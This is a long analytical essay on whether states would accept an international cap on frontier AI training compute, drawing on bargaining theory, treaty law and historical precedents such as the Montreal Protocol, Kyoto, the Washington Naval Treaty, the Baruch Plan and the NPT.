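Gruber's main case in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) is the European Monetary System, an arrangement among European governments to keep their exchange rates close together. Gruber argues that Italy and the United Kingdom joined only because France and Germany could set up a system without them. Both governments would have preferred the earlier floating rates, but they concluded that this option was gone and that being left out would be worse than joining.

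Gruber (1999) makes a similar claim about NAFTA in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*. He argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments agreed to an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked", although nobody had bullied them into it.

The NAFTA evidence is mixed. Canada fits the argument fairly well. Cameron's *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining* reports that Canadian politicians expected neither substantial economic benefits nor more political influence from a three-country deal. Mexico fits less well because, on Cameron's account, it sought economic benefits. Fear of American protectionism can also explain the same behaviour. If the United States was going to close its market anyway, Canada and Mexico lost nothing to the agreement and may have gained from it. Gruber's claim requires that the agreement itself, or the prospect of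 it, made the old situation unavailable, and it is hard to know what would have happened without it. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of the book, praises Gruber's insight into why states join but disputes his explanation for the growing number and strength of international institutions.

The creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a clearer example. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision. The United States and the European Community wanted new agreements on intellectual property and services, along with weak limits on farm subsidies, and realised that developing countries would not sign them. *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (Christiano 2015) describes their solution, the Single Undertaking. The two powers would leave the 1947 GATT, and with it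 the commitments members had made over more than forty years, and found a new GATT with the extra agreements attached. A developing country would have to accept the whole package or lose the benefit of the old commitments. The two powers produced about half of the world's output in 1994, so few countries could do without access to their markets.

Christiano believes that developing countries benefited, though most of the gains went to rich ones. But he also quotes the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, who reports that in several economic models some developing countries would lose income from the deal, at least in the short run. Both claims can be true if the first compares the package with having no trade agreement and the second compares it with keeping the old one. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) distinguishes bargaining by the rules, which makes nobody worse off, from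 bargaining by power, which may make some countries worse off. He finds that governments opened GATT rounds by the rules and closed them by power. A veto over changes to an agreement is therefore worth much less if the strongest members can abandon the agreement and write another.

The United States and China together would have go-it-alone power over most other countries on a compute cap. Nearly all frontier developers are in those two states, so a cap between them would provide much of the safety by itself, and refusing to supply chips would put states that stayed out at a disadvantage. Taiwan and the Netherlands would be harder to bypass, because a chip embargo depends on firms there.

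Neither frontier state has this kind of power over the other. The United States could make refusal worse for China by restricting chips, but it would gain little from capping its own developers while Chinese ones caught up. A cap on either country alone therefore fails the first condition. If either stays out, the result is nearly the same as having no agreement, so each will compare a cap with continuing the race.

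### Which agreement, if several would help everyone?

Even if both frontier states would gain from a cap, they still have to agree on which cap. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off, and the set of such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. The political scientist Stephen Krasner uses this idea to explain negotiations over broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite observation. He finds that states in these fields disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that the answer depended on their interests and relative power. The difficulty was seldom that they had overlooked a deal that would benefit everyone. In some fields they never agreed on any common rules.

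The start date of a compute cap could cause this sort of dispute. An immediate cap would stop new training while American models are ahead. A cap that started a year later would give Chinese developers time to reach the permitted level before it took effect. Suppose the gains, compared with no agreement, are as follows.

| Option | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Cap starts now | +6 | +2 |
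| Cap starts in a year | +2 | +6 |

Both caps satisfy International Paretianism, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. The negotiators would not need an outsider to tell them that everyone would gain from a cap.

Each state also has a reason to hold out for the option it prefers, which is worth 4 more to it than the other. If it loses 0.5 for every month of argument because the race continues, holding out is worthwhile as long as it expects the other side to give way within eight months. If both sides expect that, both hold out, though they can't both be right. The state that can better tolerate having no agreement is likely to get the option it prefers, so a government has some reason to hide its worry about the race.

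Krasner and Gruber both emphasise power, but the losers in their accounts are in different positions. With the starting dates above, the state that gets its worse option still gains 2 compared with having no agreement. Italy, on Gruber's account, would have preferred no monetary system at all. A government that calls a treaty unfair may be in the first position and want a larger share of the gains, or in the second and want the others to drop the treaty.

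### A fair starting point

Christiano, a philosopher, tries to say what fair bargaining between states would involve. He focuses more on the process of negotiation than on the result, because the parties value different things and it may be unclear whether they exchanged equal amounts. He thinks fairness between individuals requires roughly equal access to relevant information and equal opportunity to refuse or leave. More generally, he thinks people should have power over a decision in proportion to what they have at stake in it, before taking their wealth into account.

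The large differences in population between states complicate this. Christiano concludes that, other things being equal, bargaining power should rise with population but not with wealth. By this standard India, with about four times as many people as the United States, has a strong claim to influence over a compute cap. But in the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would sit on the executive council at first.

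Real negotiations tend to work the other way round. A party with little at stake can walk away more easily, which gives it more power, and in trade talks that party is often the richer one. Christiano mentions poor countries that could barely afford to send one representative to conferences where rich countries had teams of specialists. Some of these countries did not realise how weak the agreement on farm subsidies was. Rich countries also broke up coalitions of developing countries by offering small side payments to individual members.

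He suggests sharing information and forming stronger coalitions, but he admits that these only partly correct the imbalance and that his principles do not yet amount to a voting rule. A fair starting point is therefore hard to use as a baseline. Nobody can look up the 9 that C would have obtained in the worked example, but one can check whether C had the technical staff to assess the cap, took part in drafting the text, and could have refused without losing access to chips it already relied on.

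### What pressure does the law allow?

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains most of the rules on how states make treaties. A UN conference completed it in 1969, and it entered into force in 1980. The United States signed it but has never ratified it, though it accepts much of its content as customary law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", meaning one that is not a party to the treaty, without that state's consent (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980).

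A compute cap between A and B therefore cannot make it illegal for C to train a large model. But Article 34 also gives C no right to buy chips from A and B. They can change their own conduct under the treaty, however much this hurts C, unless they have promised C otherwise, for instance in a trade agreement. In the worked example, C is still legally free to refuse, but its position falls from 10 to 5.

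Two other articles concern pressure on a state to sign. Under Article 51, as reproduced by AALCO, an Asian and African intergovernmental legal organisation, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative personally, "through acts or threats directed against him". Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. If A threatened to bomb C's data centres unless C joined the cap, C's signature would have no legal effect.

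Article 52 does not mention economic pressure, and lawyers usually read "force" in the Charter as armed force. The conference that wrote the article addressed other kinds of pressure in the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which deplores the fact that states have sometimes had to conclude treaties under "pressure exerted in various forms" and condemns such pressure. But the declaration is separate from the Convention (United Nations, 1969). The conference asked the Secretary-General to bring it to the attention of the main UN bodies, but did not make treaties concluded under such pressure void.

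C could also cite a 1970 United Nations General Assembly resolution, which recalls a duty to refrain from military, political, economic or any other coercion aimed against a state's political independence or territorial integrity. C might argue that A and B attack its independence when they use chips to dictate its technology policy. A and B would answer that they are only refusing to sell dangerous equipment. Even if C proved that the pressure was wrongful, it would not have shown that its signature was void.

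So a treaty signed under economic pressure is probably valid, which leaves states with large markets or scarce technology a lot of room to press others into signing. A broader legal ban would also be hard to apply to the situations Gruber describes, because France and Germany did not have to threaten anyone. They could go ahead without the others. One way to tell whether the chip restrictions protect the agreement or pressure C to join is to ask whether A and B would keep them if C could never join. If they would, because chips in C could undermine the cap, the restrictions protect the agreement. If they would drop them, the purpose was to get C to sign. An outside court would find this hard to establish, since A and B can always say they are protecting the cap.

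### When may others override a refusal?

Some people think that states should not always be free to refuse. Their main argument concerns global public goods, which benefit a state whether or not it helps to provide them. A stable climate is the usual example, and protection from an AI catastrophe would be another. If a treaty needs everyone's consent, any state can hold out for better terms or leave others to provide the good.

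Christiano accepts a version of this argument, though he thinks international law should normally get its authority from the consent of states. He argues that states are still the only large institutions that answer directly to ordinary people, so people have little say in a rule made without their state's agreement. He also thinks the freedom to refuse is useful when nobody knows the best solution, because it lets different groups of states try different ones.

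But Christiano believes that certain aims are morally mandatory, including international security and the avoidance of environmental catastrophe. A state that refuses to join a treaty needed for one of these aims owes the others an acceptable explanation. It may say that the treaty would not work and that an alternative might be better, or that its burden under the treaty would be crushing or severely unfair. It may not reject the vast majority of scientific opinion, benefit from others' efforts while contributing nothing, or insist on its own preferred plan when this would wreck a plan that serves everybody. If a state has no acceptable reason, others may pressure it and in some cases coerce it. He sees this as an extension of existing law, under which states can leave some agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only for very good reasons.

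Someone still has to decide which refusals are unacceptable. Christiano rejects simple voting. One vote per state ignores enormous differences in population, while one vote per person would let China outvote Vietnam on any matter between them. Either method could impose laws that do not fit a country's institutions.

In *International Law*, Posner (2006) doubts that any suitable institution is available. He agrees that governments do not always accept rules that would benefit their citizens, because citizens find it hard to monitor and punish their governments. That seems to support overriding a government's refusal, but he also points out that international law lasts only as long as states support it.

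Posner's example is military intervention to stop atrocities. If each state could decide for itself when to intervene, some would use atrocities as a pretext for aggression. If only the Security Council may decide, powerful states control the decision, and as of 2006 the Council had never authorised an intervention to stop genocide. NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was illegal because the Council had not approved it, though Posner thinks it probably saved thousands of lives. Philosophers have proposed a more democratic United Nations or a pact among European democracies, but Posner objects that they do not say what makes these proposals feasible, the same complaint he makes about climate proposals.

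A state could also use AI risk as a pretext, exaggerating the danger from a competitor's models to hold back the competitor's economy. Since the United States and China can each veto Security Council measures, any rule the Council imposed would in practice bind only the other states. Those states could reasonably object that the countries responsible for most of the danger had exempted themselves.

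Christiano's test would not currently allow much coercion in support of a compute cap. Experts disagree about the danger from frontier AI far more than climate scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet, so a government that declines to join because it doubts the danger, and explains why, is within the range of reasonable disagreement. A government that accepted the danger but refused so that its own companies could overtake those under the cap would not have that defence. Christiano also requires that the states making the agreement represent their people and negotiate fairly with other states. China is not a democracy, and a text that Washington and Beijing drafted alone and then presented to other states would probably fail both conditions.

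## What did earlier treaties do when costs fell unevenly?

If the participation constraint holds, states that expected to lose from past treaties with unequal burdens should have stayed out, obtained compensation, or signed because refusing would have left them worse off. Six cases allow a rough test: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement on climate change, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

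### Montreal: the American calculation

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that these chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. Later decisions required a near-total phase-out instead, by the end of 1995.

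In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) asks why the United States championed the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He compares the effects that analysts at the time expected each treaty to have on the United States alone. The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and are in billions of 1985 dollars. He derives the Kyoto figures, in billions of 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

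| Scenario | US benefits | US costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal, the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, the United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The benefits the EPA estimated are largely deaths avoided up to 2165, so they depend heavily on how one values lives in the distant future. Estimates based on a 1997 Canadian study run only to 2060 and put the worldwide benefits at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the EPA's figure for the United States. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by cutting CFCs unilaterally.

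The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans on its own in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, first attacked the science, then supported an international freeze in 1986, after American firms had made progress on substitutes. Sunstein thinks these firms probably also saw a chance to outsell foreign competitors. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously.

This is better evidence for the self-interest account than most historical examples, because analysts estimated the American interest before the government decided. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs and helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration. Gardiner complained that arguments of this kind infer the interest from the vote, but the study makes that inference unnecessary here.

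European governments were reluctant for longer. The United Kingdom exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries. The European Community wanted a freeze and the United States wanted a 95% cut, and they settled on a 50% cut. By 1990 the Community was pressing for complete elimination, and Imperial Chemical Industries had noticed that it could make money from substitutes. The Europeans changed their minds without being paid to, because their own estimates of the danger and the cost had changed.

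### Montreal: delay, money and trade limits

Developing countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol. India and China pointed out that countries with under a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. CFC use in India and China was small but rising, as more families could afford refrigerators. Sunstein adds that the skin cancer risk mainly threatens light-skinned people, so many developing countries expected smaller health benefits.

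The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. But very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, and India and China made their participation conditional on financial help, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

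In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. In the earlier notation, the payment *p* roughly equals the state's cost, so even a government that cared nothing about the ozone layer should break even.

The Multilateral Fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, with another $80 million for the accession of India and China. Every later three-year budget up to 2023 was between $450 million and $573 million, according to the Fund's figures. The budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, but about $429 million of that comes from the previous period, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*. By 2025 governments had pledged $5.1 billion in total and the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion, according to its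 *Pioneering environmental change*. Even without adjustment for inflation, the pledges to compensate the losers are under 1% of the world's net gain, which the Canadian-based estimates put at roughly $900 billion.

The payments have also continued for 35 years. Governments are due to negotiate the 2027–2029 budget in November 2026, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations.

The treaty also used trade restrictions to make staying out costly. From 1990 parties could not import the main CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty then banned imports from non-parties of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties also agreed to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have included many electronics. Non-parties that could show they were obeying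 the limits were exempt.

South Korea is the best candidate for a state that joined the Montreal Protocol at a loss. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its costs of adapting well above what it could expect from the Protocol's Multilateral Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol's trade rules threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. Leaving aside the health benefits, it was probably worse off than it would have been with no treaty, but better off than if it had stayed out.

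The OECD lists other reasons why South Korea might have joined, including public concern about ozone and access to new technology, so the trade rules may not have been decisive. The parties also never carried out the most frightening part of the threat, a ban on goods made with CFCs. They decided against it in 1993, a year after South Korea joined, because detecting the traces would have cost more than it was worth.

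The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications by states or regional organisations that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986. A government that ratified early therefore did not have to limit its own industry while most of the market carried on as before. Under Miotti's draft for AI, by contrast, any two ratifications would be enough. (Why such thresholds matter belongs to the theory of coalition size, which comes later.)

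Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by over 95% when Sunstein wrote, and scientists expected the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century. Compliance was good, but Russia missed its deadline in 1996, and smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for developed countries, including Russia and most of Eastern Europe, but none for China, India or other developing countries. Together, the countries with targets had to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States agreed to a cut of 7%, Japan 6% and the European Union 8%.

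The Kyoto Protocol's similar percentage targets required very different amounts of effort. Russia's target was its 1990 level, but its economy had shrunk so much that its emissions were already 30% below that, and it could sell the unused permits. Germany's emissions had fallen after it absorbed the failing industries of East Germany. Nordhaus and Boyer's central estimate was that compliance would cost the United States $325 billion and the whole world $217 billion. The rest of the world would therefore gain $108 billion even before counting climate benefits, mostly because Russia and Eastern Europe would be selling permits.

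Kyoto's expected climate benefits for the world were only $96 billion, about $120 billion less than its costs. On these figures, at least one country would have lost however the costs and benefits were redistributed. Other economists valued the benefits much more highly, and some governments hoped Kyoto would lead to a broader, more effective treaty. But Sunstein's argument depends only on American decision-makers having believed something like the unfavourable figures, and he thinks most of them did.

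In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind the United States without binding developing countries over the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second test, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Senators evidently tolerated unequal obligations when a treaty cost little and benefited Americans greatly. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

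Sunstein expected widespread failure among the states that joined the Kyoto Protocol. In 2003, for example, Canada's emissions were 24% above their 1990 level, while its target was 6% below that level. Canada later withdrew. The remaining states with targets for 2008–2012 all met them, some by buying credits abroad, so he was too pessimistic about formal compliance. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by about half between 1990 and 2012, mainly in countries without targets.

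On the estimates Sunstein uses, Japan and several western European countries probably accepted a small loss under Kyoto compared with having no treaty. They may have cared about people elsewhere, wanted a good reputation, or doubted that anyone would enforce the targets, since Kyoto had no trade penalties like Montreal's. Accepting a loss is some evidence against a strict version of International Paretianism, though it fits Lefkowitz's milder claim that states have limited altruism.

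Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state chooses its own target. It must submit and update this target but has no legal duty to meet it. A government can promise only what it planned to do anyway, so hardly any state need expect to lose by joining. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 194 parties to the agreement. Even so, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and gave notice again in 2025. By September 2025, only 57 parties had submitted the targets due that February.

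Global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015, when the Paris Agreement was adopted. Forecasts now predict less warming than they did then, but solar panels and batteries have also become far cheaper, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement. The agreement gained participation mostly by requiring less of countries, and AI negotiators might be tempted to do the same.

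### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they joined France and Italy in limiting the total tonnage of their capital ships, the largest warships. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Like a compute cap, the treaty put numerical limits on technology that states had not yet built, but its unequal limits also made a ranking of the parties legally binding.

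Japan had asked for a limit of 70% of the American tonnage and received 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. By that theory, the American fleet would have too small a margin for an attack if Japan had 70% of its tonnage, since it would be only 43% larger than Japan's (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), but it would have enough at 60%, when it would be 67% larger.

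Japan accepted anyway, largely because the alternative was a shipbuilding race. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, did not think Japan could outbuild a country with a much larger economy. He also obtained a mutual pledge by the United States, Britain and Japan not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made an American attack harder. American codebreakers had read Japanese telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%, so the United States had little reason to offer more.

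Japan probably did better than it would have in an unrestricted race, but it did worse than it would have with equality or the ratio its navy wanted. The United States also made a sacrifice by scrapping unfinished ships that would have helped give it the world's strongest fleet.

The bargain lasted as long as Japanese leaders saw it this way. By the early 1930s, officers who resented the ratio had gained control of the navy, and the army had seized Manchuria. Japan demanded equal limits, did not get them, and in December 1934 gave the required two years' notice, which ended the treaty for all parties in December 1936. The treaty had also pushed competition into cruisers, whose total tonnage it did not limit, until another treaty restricted them in 1930.

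### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining. The authority would have broad inspection powers, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

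The Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the process had broken down halfway, only the United States would have had bombs, and it would also have had a good map of Soviet industry. Even if the United States had completed every step, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

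A worked example, again with invented numbers, shows how much the order of steps can matter. Suppose the completed plan was worth +10 to the Soviet Union compared with refusing, and a breakdown halfway was worth −30. If *q* is the probability that the United States carries out its side, joining is worthwhile only if:

10 × *q* − 30 × (1 − *q*) ≥ 0

This requires *q* to be at least 75%. Stalin was unlikely to trust the United States that much, and he seemed to have little to lose by refusing, because Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb with help from spies. They tested one in August 1949. The American offer included no payment that could make up for the risk.

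The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The United States refused because it would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

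Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any arrangement that left him without a bomb. If he would not have, changing the order of the Baruch Plan's steps would not have won his agreement. Either way, the Soviet Union expected to do worse under the plan than outside it, and nobody could safely force it to join.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which came into force in 1970, is even more openly unequal than the naval treaty. It forbids nuclear weapons to every state except the five that had tested one before 1967, which may keep theirs for the time being. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races, describes how other states came to accept this.

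By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading to new states. Countries without the bomb objected that they would be giving up a right for nothing in return. Some of them were in a strong position, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build weapons within a decade. The two superpowers then revised the text. The final version promises access to civilian nuclear technology and says that inspections must not hamper economic development. It also commits the parties to pursue talks on disarmament, but sets no deadline for the nuclear states to disarm.

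The historian Dane Swango, cited by Stafford and Trager, disputes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty traded technology for restraint. He argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping members and was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer of technology was essential to winning over the states that would have to do without nuclear weapons.

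Swango's second point matters for any AI treaty that offers benefits to its members. If a state can get the same technology without joining, the offer gives it no reason to sign. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers of nuclear technology began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that this persuaded some states to join the NPT. But other studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons.

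Security guarantees and pressure were probably at least as important for several countries. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, but both took about six years to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after signing it. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea, where it had troops, to give up buying a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs.

Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, in return for reactor fuel and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine may have expected to gain when it signed, but it had no way to make Russia keep its promise.

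India, Pakistan and Israel all had serious security fears. They valued the option of a bomb more than anything the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered, and stayed out. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, and left in 2003, though many members do not recognise its departure. Most other states gave up weapons they had no firm plans to build, and in return their neighbours did the same. These states were worse off than they would have been under a treaty that gave all members equal rights, but probably no worse off than with no treaty.

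Nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains part of this gap, but alliances and the cost of a weapons programme would have discouraged many governments anyway.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who bore the main costs | What brought reluctant states in | Did any state join at a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | CFC producers; growing users in developing countries | Cheap substitutes, extra time, the Fund, trade limits | South Korea probably did in money terms, compared with no treaty |
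| Kyoto | The United States, had it joined; Canada and Japan | Lenient targets and permits to sell | Probably several, by small amounts, compared with no treaty |
| Paris | Whoever makes and keeps an ambitious pledge | Freedom to choose one's own target | Few, if any, had to |
| Washington | Japan in rank; the United States in scrapped ships | Fear of a race; limits on Pacific bases | Japan did compared with equality, but not compared with a race |
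| Baruch | The Soviet Union, during the transition | Nothing it valued enough | No, because it refused |
| NPT | States that gave up the right to a bomb | Civilian technology, alliances, pressure | Many did compared with equal rights, few compared with no treaty |

No leading power in these cases accepted and kept a treaty that it expected to leave it much worse off than no agreement. The Soviet Union refused in 1946, the United States refused Kyoto, and Japan left the naval treaty when its leaders no longer thought the terms served them. Among the states that joined, the one most likely to have lost heavily is South Korea, which depended on other countries' markets. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that Posner and Weisbach's principle is close to correct for states that others cannot coerce and too strict for states that they can.

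But these are famous treaties, not a random sample, and Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two protocols. Only the ozone and climate treaties have estimates of national gains made at the time. For the arms treaties, researchers have to infer governments' expectations from their statements and actions, which makes it easier to find the pattern one is looking for.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

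Frontier AI has few producers, so a compute cap looks more like the Washington Naval Treaty than the Kyoto Protocol. Two governments could negotiate the core of it, but no other country could take the place of either if it refused, and a ranking that seems tolerable now may not seem so later. Japan accepted 60% of American capital ship tonnage partly because it expected to lose an arms race. If China expects to close a gap of several months in AI, it might ask for a much larger share than Japan got.

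The Montreal Protocol is a less encouraging precedent for a compute cap than its success suggests. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it could begin alone and had no reason to cheat. A compute cap that bound only American companies would delay frontier development by a few months, until Chinese companies caught up. In that respect a cap resembles the Kyoto Protocol, where a country acting alone would have borne costs without benefiting. A cap could still resemble Montreal if both countries took part and the danger were as great as supporters of a cap believe.

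AI companies also have more to lose than CFC producers did. US firms sold a little over $500 million of CFCs in 1987, according to the OECD. The industries that used CFCs provided $28 billion a year in goods and services, but they could switch to other chemicals, which DuPont could sell them. The MIRI draft would let AI developers keep their existing models but forbid them to train the more capable ones on which they expect to compete, and they have no safe substitute ready. If researchers found a way to build equally useful models without the danger, some companies might change sides, as DuPont did.

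Thirteen years passed between Rowland and Molina's paper and the Montreal Protocol. In 1985, a preliminary treaty, the Vienna Convention, committed states to research and cooperation and left the limits for later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for this approach, and that an agreement would need to set limits from the start and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later. That is harder to negotiate, because governments would have to accept the costs before agreeing on how the restrictions would end.

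The danger from AI is also more disputed. European governments called the case against CFCs speculative until British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the risk of an AI catastrophe, so no agency can yet produce a table for a compute cap that would convince sceptics, as the EPA's analysis helped to do for Montreal. A serious accident might change this, but agreement about the danger would not be enough. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both knew what an atomic bomb could do, but could not agree on who should disarm first.

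## Who would gain and who would lose from a cap on training compute?

A cap on training compute would reduce a danger that all countries share, but most of the losses would fall on the countries that build frontier AI and those that make or buy large numbers of chips. Even without official estimates for each country, we can see who would lose what, how the cap's design would change those losses, and how much extra safety a government would have to expect before accepting them.

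### A break-even test

Compared with having no agreement, a state gains from a cap if:

expected cut in the probability of catastrophe × value of survival > what the state gives up

The value of survival is how much better an ordinary future is than a catastrophe, measured on the same scale as the costs. Suppose a government sets this value at 100 and expects the cap to cost 5. The cap then benefits the government only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. A government that expects a cut of 1 point refuses because the benefit is worth only 1, while one that expects a cut of 10 points accepts because it gains 5 after costs.

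How much a government expects a cap to cut the risk of catastrophe depends on how high it thinks the risk is without a cap and how much of it the cap would remove. A government that puts the risk at 20% and thinks a cap would remove half of it expects a cut of 10 percentage points. A government that puts it at 2% can expect a cut of at most 2 points, however well the cap works. Another might put the risk at 20% but expect so much cheating that the cap removes only a tenth of it, also 2 points. These last two governments would both reject a cap if they needed a cut of at least 5 points to justify it. Evidence about the danger might persuade the government that doubts it, while the one that expects cheating would want better inspections.

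A cap on training compute can reduce a party's income, make its investments useless, and weaken its strategic position. It can also strengthen that position, for instance by stopping a rival from overtaking. The cost of checking compliance is a separate subject.

The test works best for the United States and China. A small country would get most of the added safety even if it stayed out, so its outside option matters more.

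### What each group would give up

The table is for a cap far below the compute used in today's largest training runs, such as MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. It leaves out the reduction in risk, which would be similar for every group because an AI catastrophe of the kind MIRI fears would affect every country.

| Group | Income given up | Investment at risk | Strategic position |
|---|---|---|---|
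| United States | Sales of more capable models and the growth they might bring | Training clusters | Stops while ahead |
| China | The same kinds of income | Training clusters and a growing chip industry | Stops while behind |
| Chip suppliers (Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan) | Orders for AI chips, memory and machines | Factories built for AI demand | Lose leverage if chips matter less |
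| Large chip importers (United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia) | Fees for hosting training runs | New data centres | Lose a way to gain influence |
| Middle powers with AI firms (such as France and Canada) | Sales of their firms' future models | Smaller clusters and stakes in start-ups | Cannot catch up |
| States with no frontier industry | Later benefits from using better models | Almost none | Little change |

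How much investment the United States would lose depends on whether companies could use their chips for something else. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. Suppose a company owns that many and uses half for research and training. The MIRI draft would let it run existing models on those 50,000 chips instead, if it could find customers. If customers needed only 30,000, the other 20,000, worth about $600 million, would sit idle.

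Milder rules would avoid much of this loss. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses policies the United States could adopt before any treaty. One would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers. Under this rule, the company in the example could keep 20,000 chips for research and move the other 30,000 to serving customers, so none would stand idle.

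China would also lose more than income under a cap. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, economic growth and a modern military. Inspectors might also see facilities with military links. He thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger of AI and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

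There is some evidence that Chinese researchers take extreme risks seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. This suggests that the two countries could agree about some of the dangers, but it does not show how much Chinese leaders would expect a cap to reduce risk. Carnegie considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

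The chip suppliers' losses depend on whether demand for chips falls. A training cap that left companies free to run ever more copies of existing models might hardly affect TSMC or ASML. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposals, one contributor preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, which he thought could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. Such restrictions would hurt the suppliers much more, since a leading chip factory can cost over $20 billion and has few other uses.

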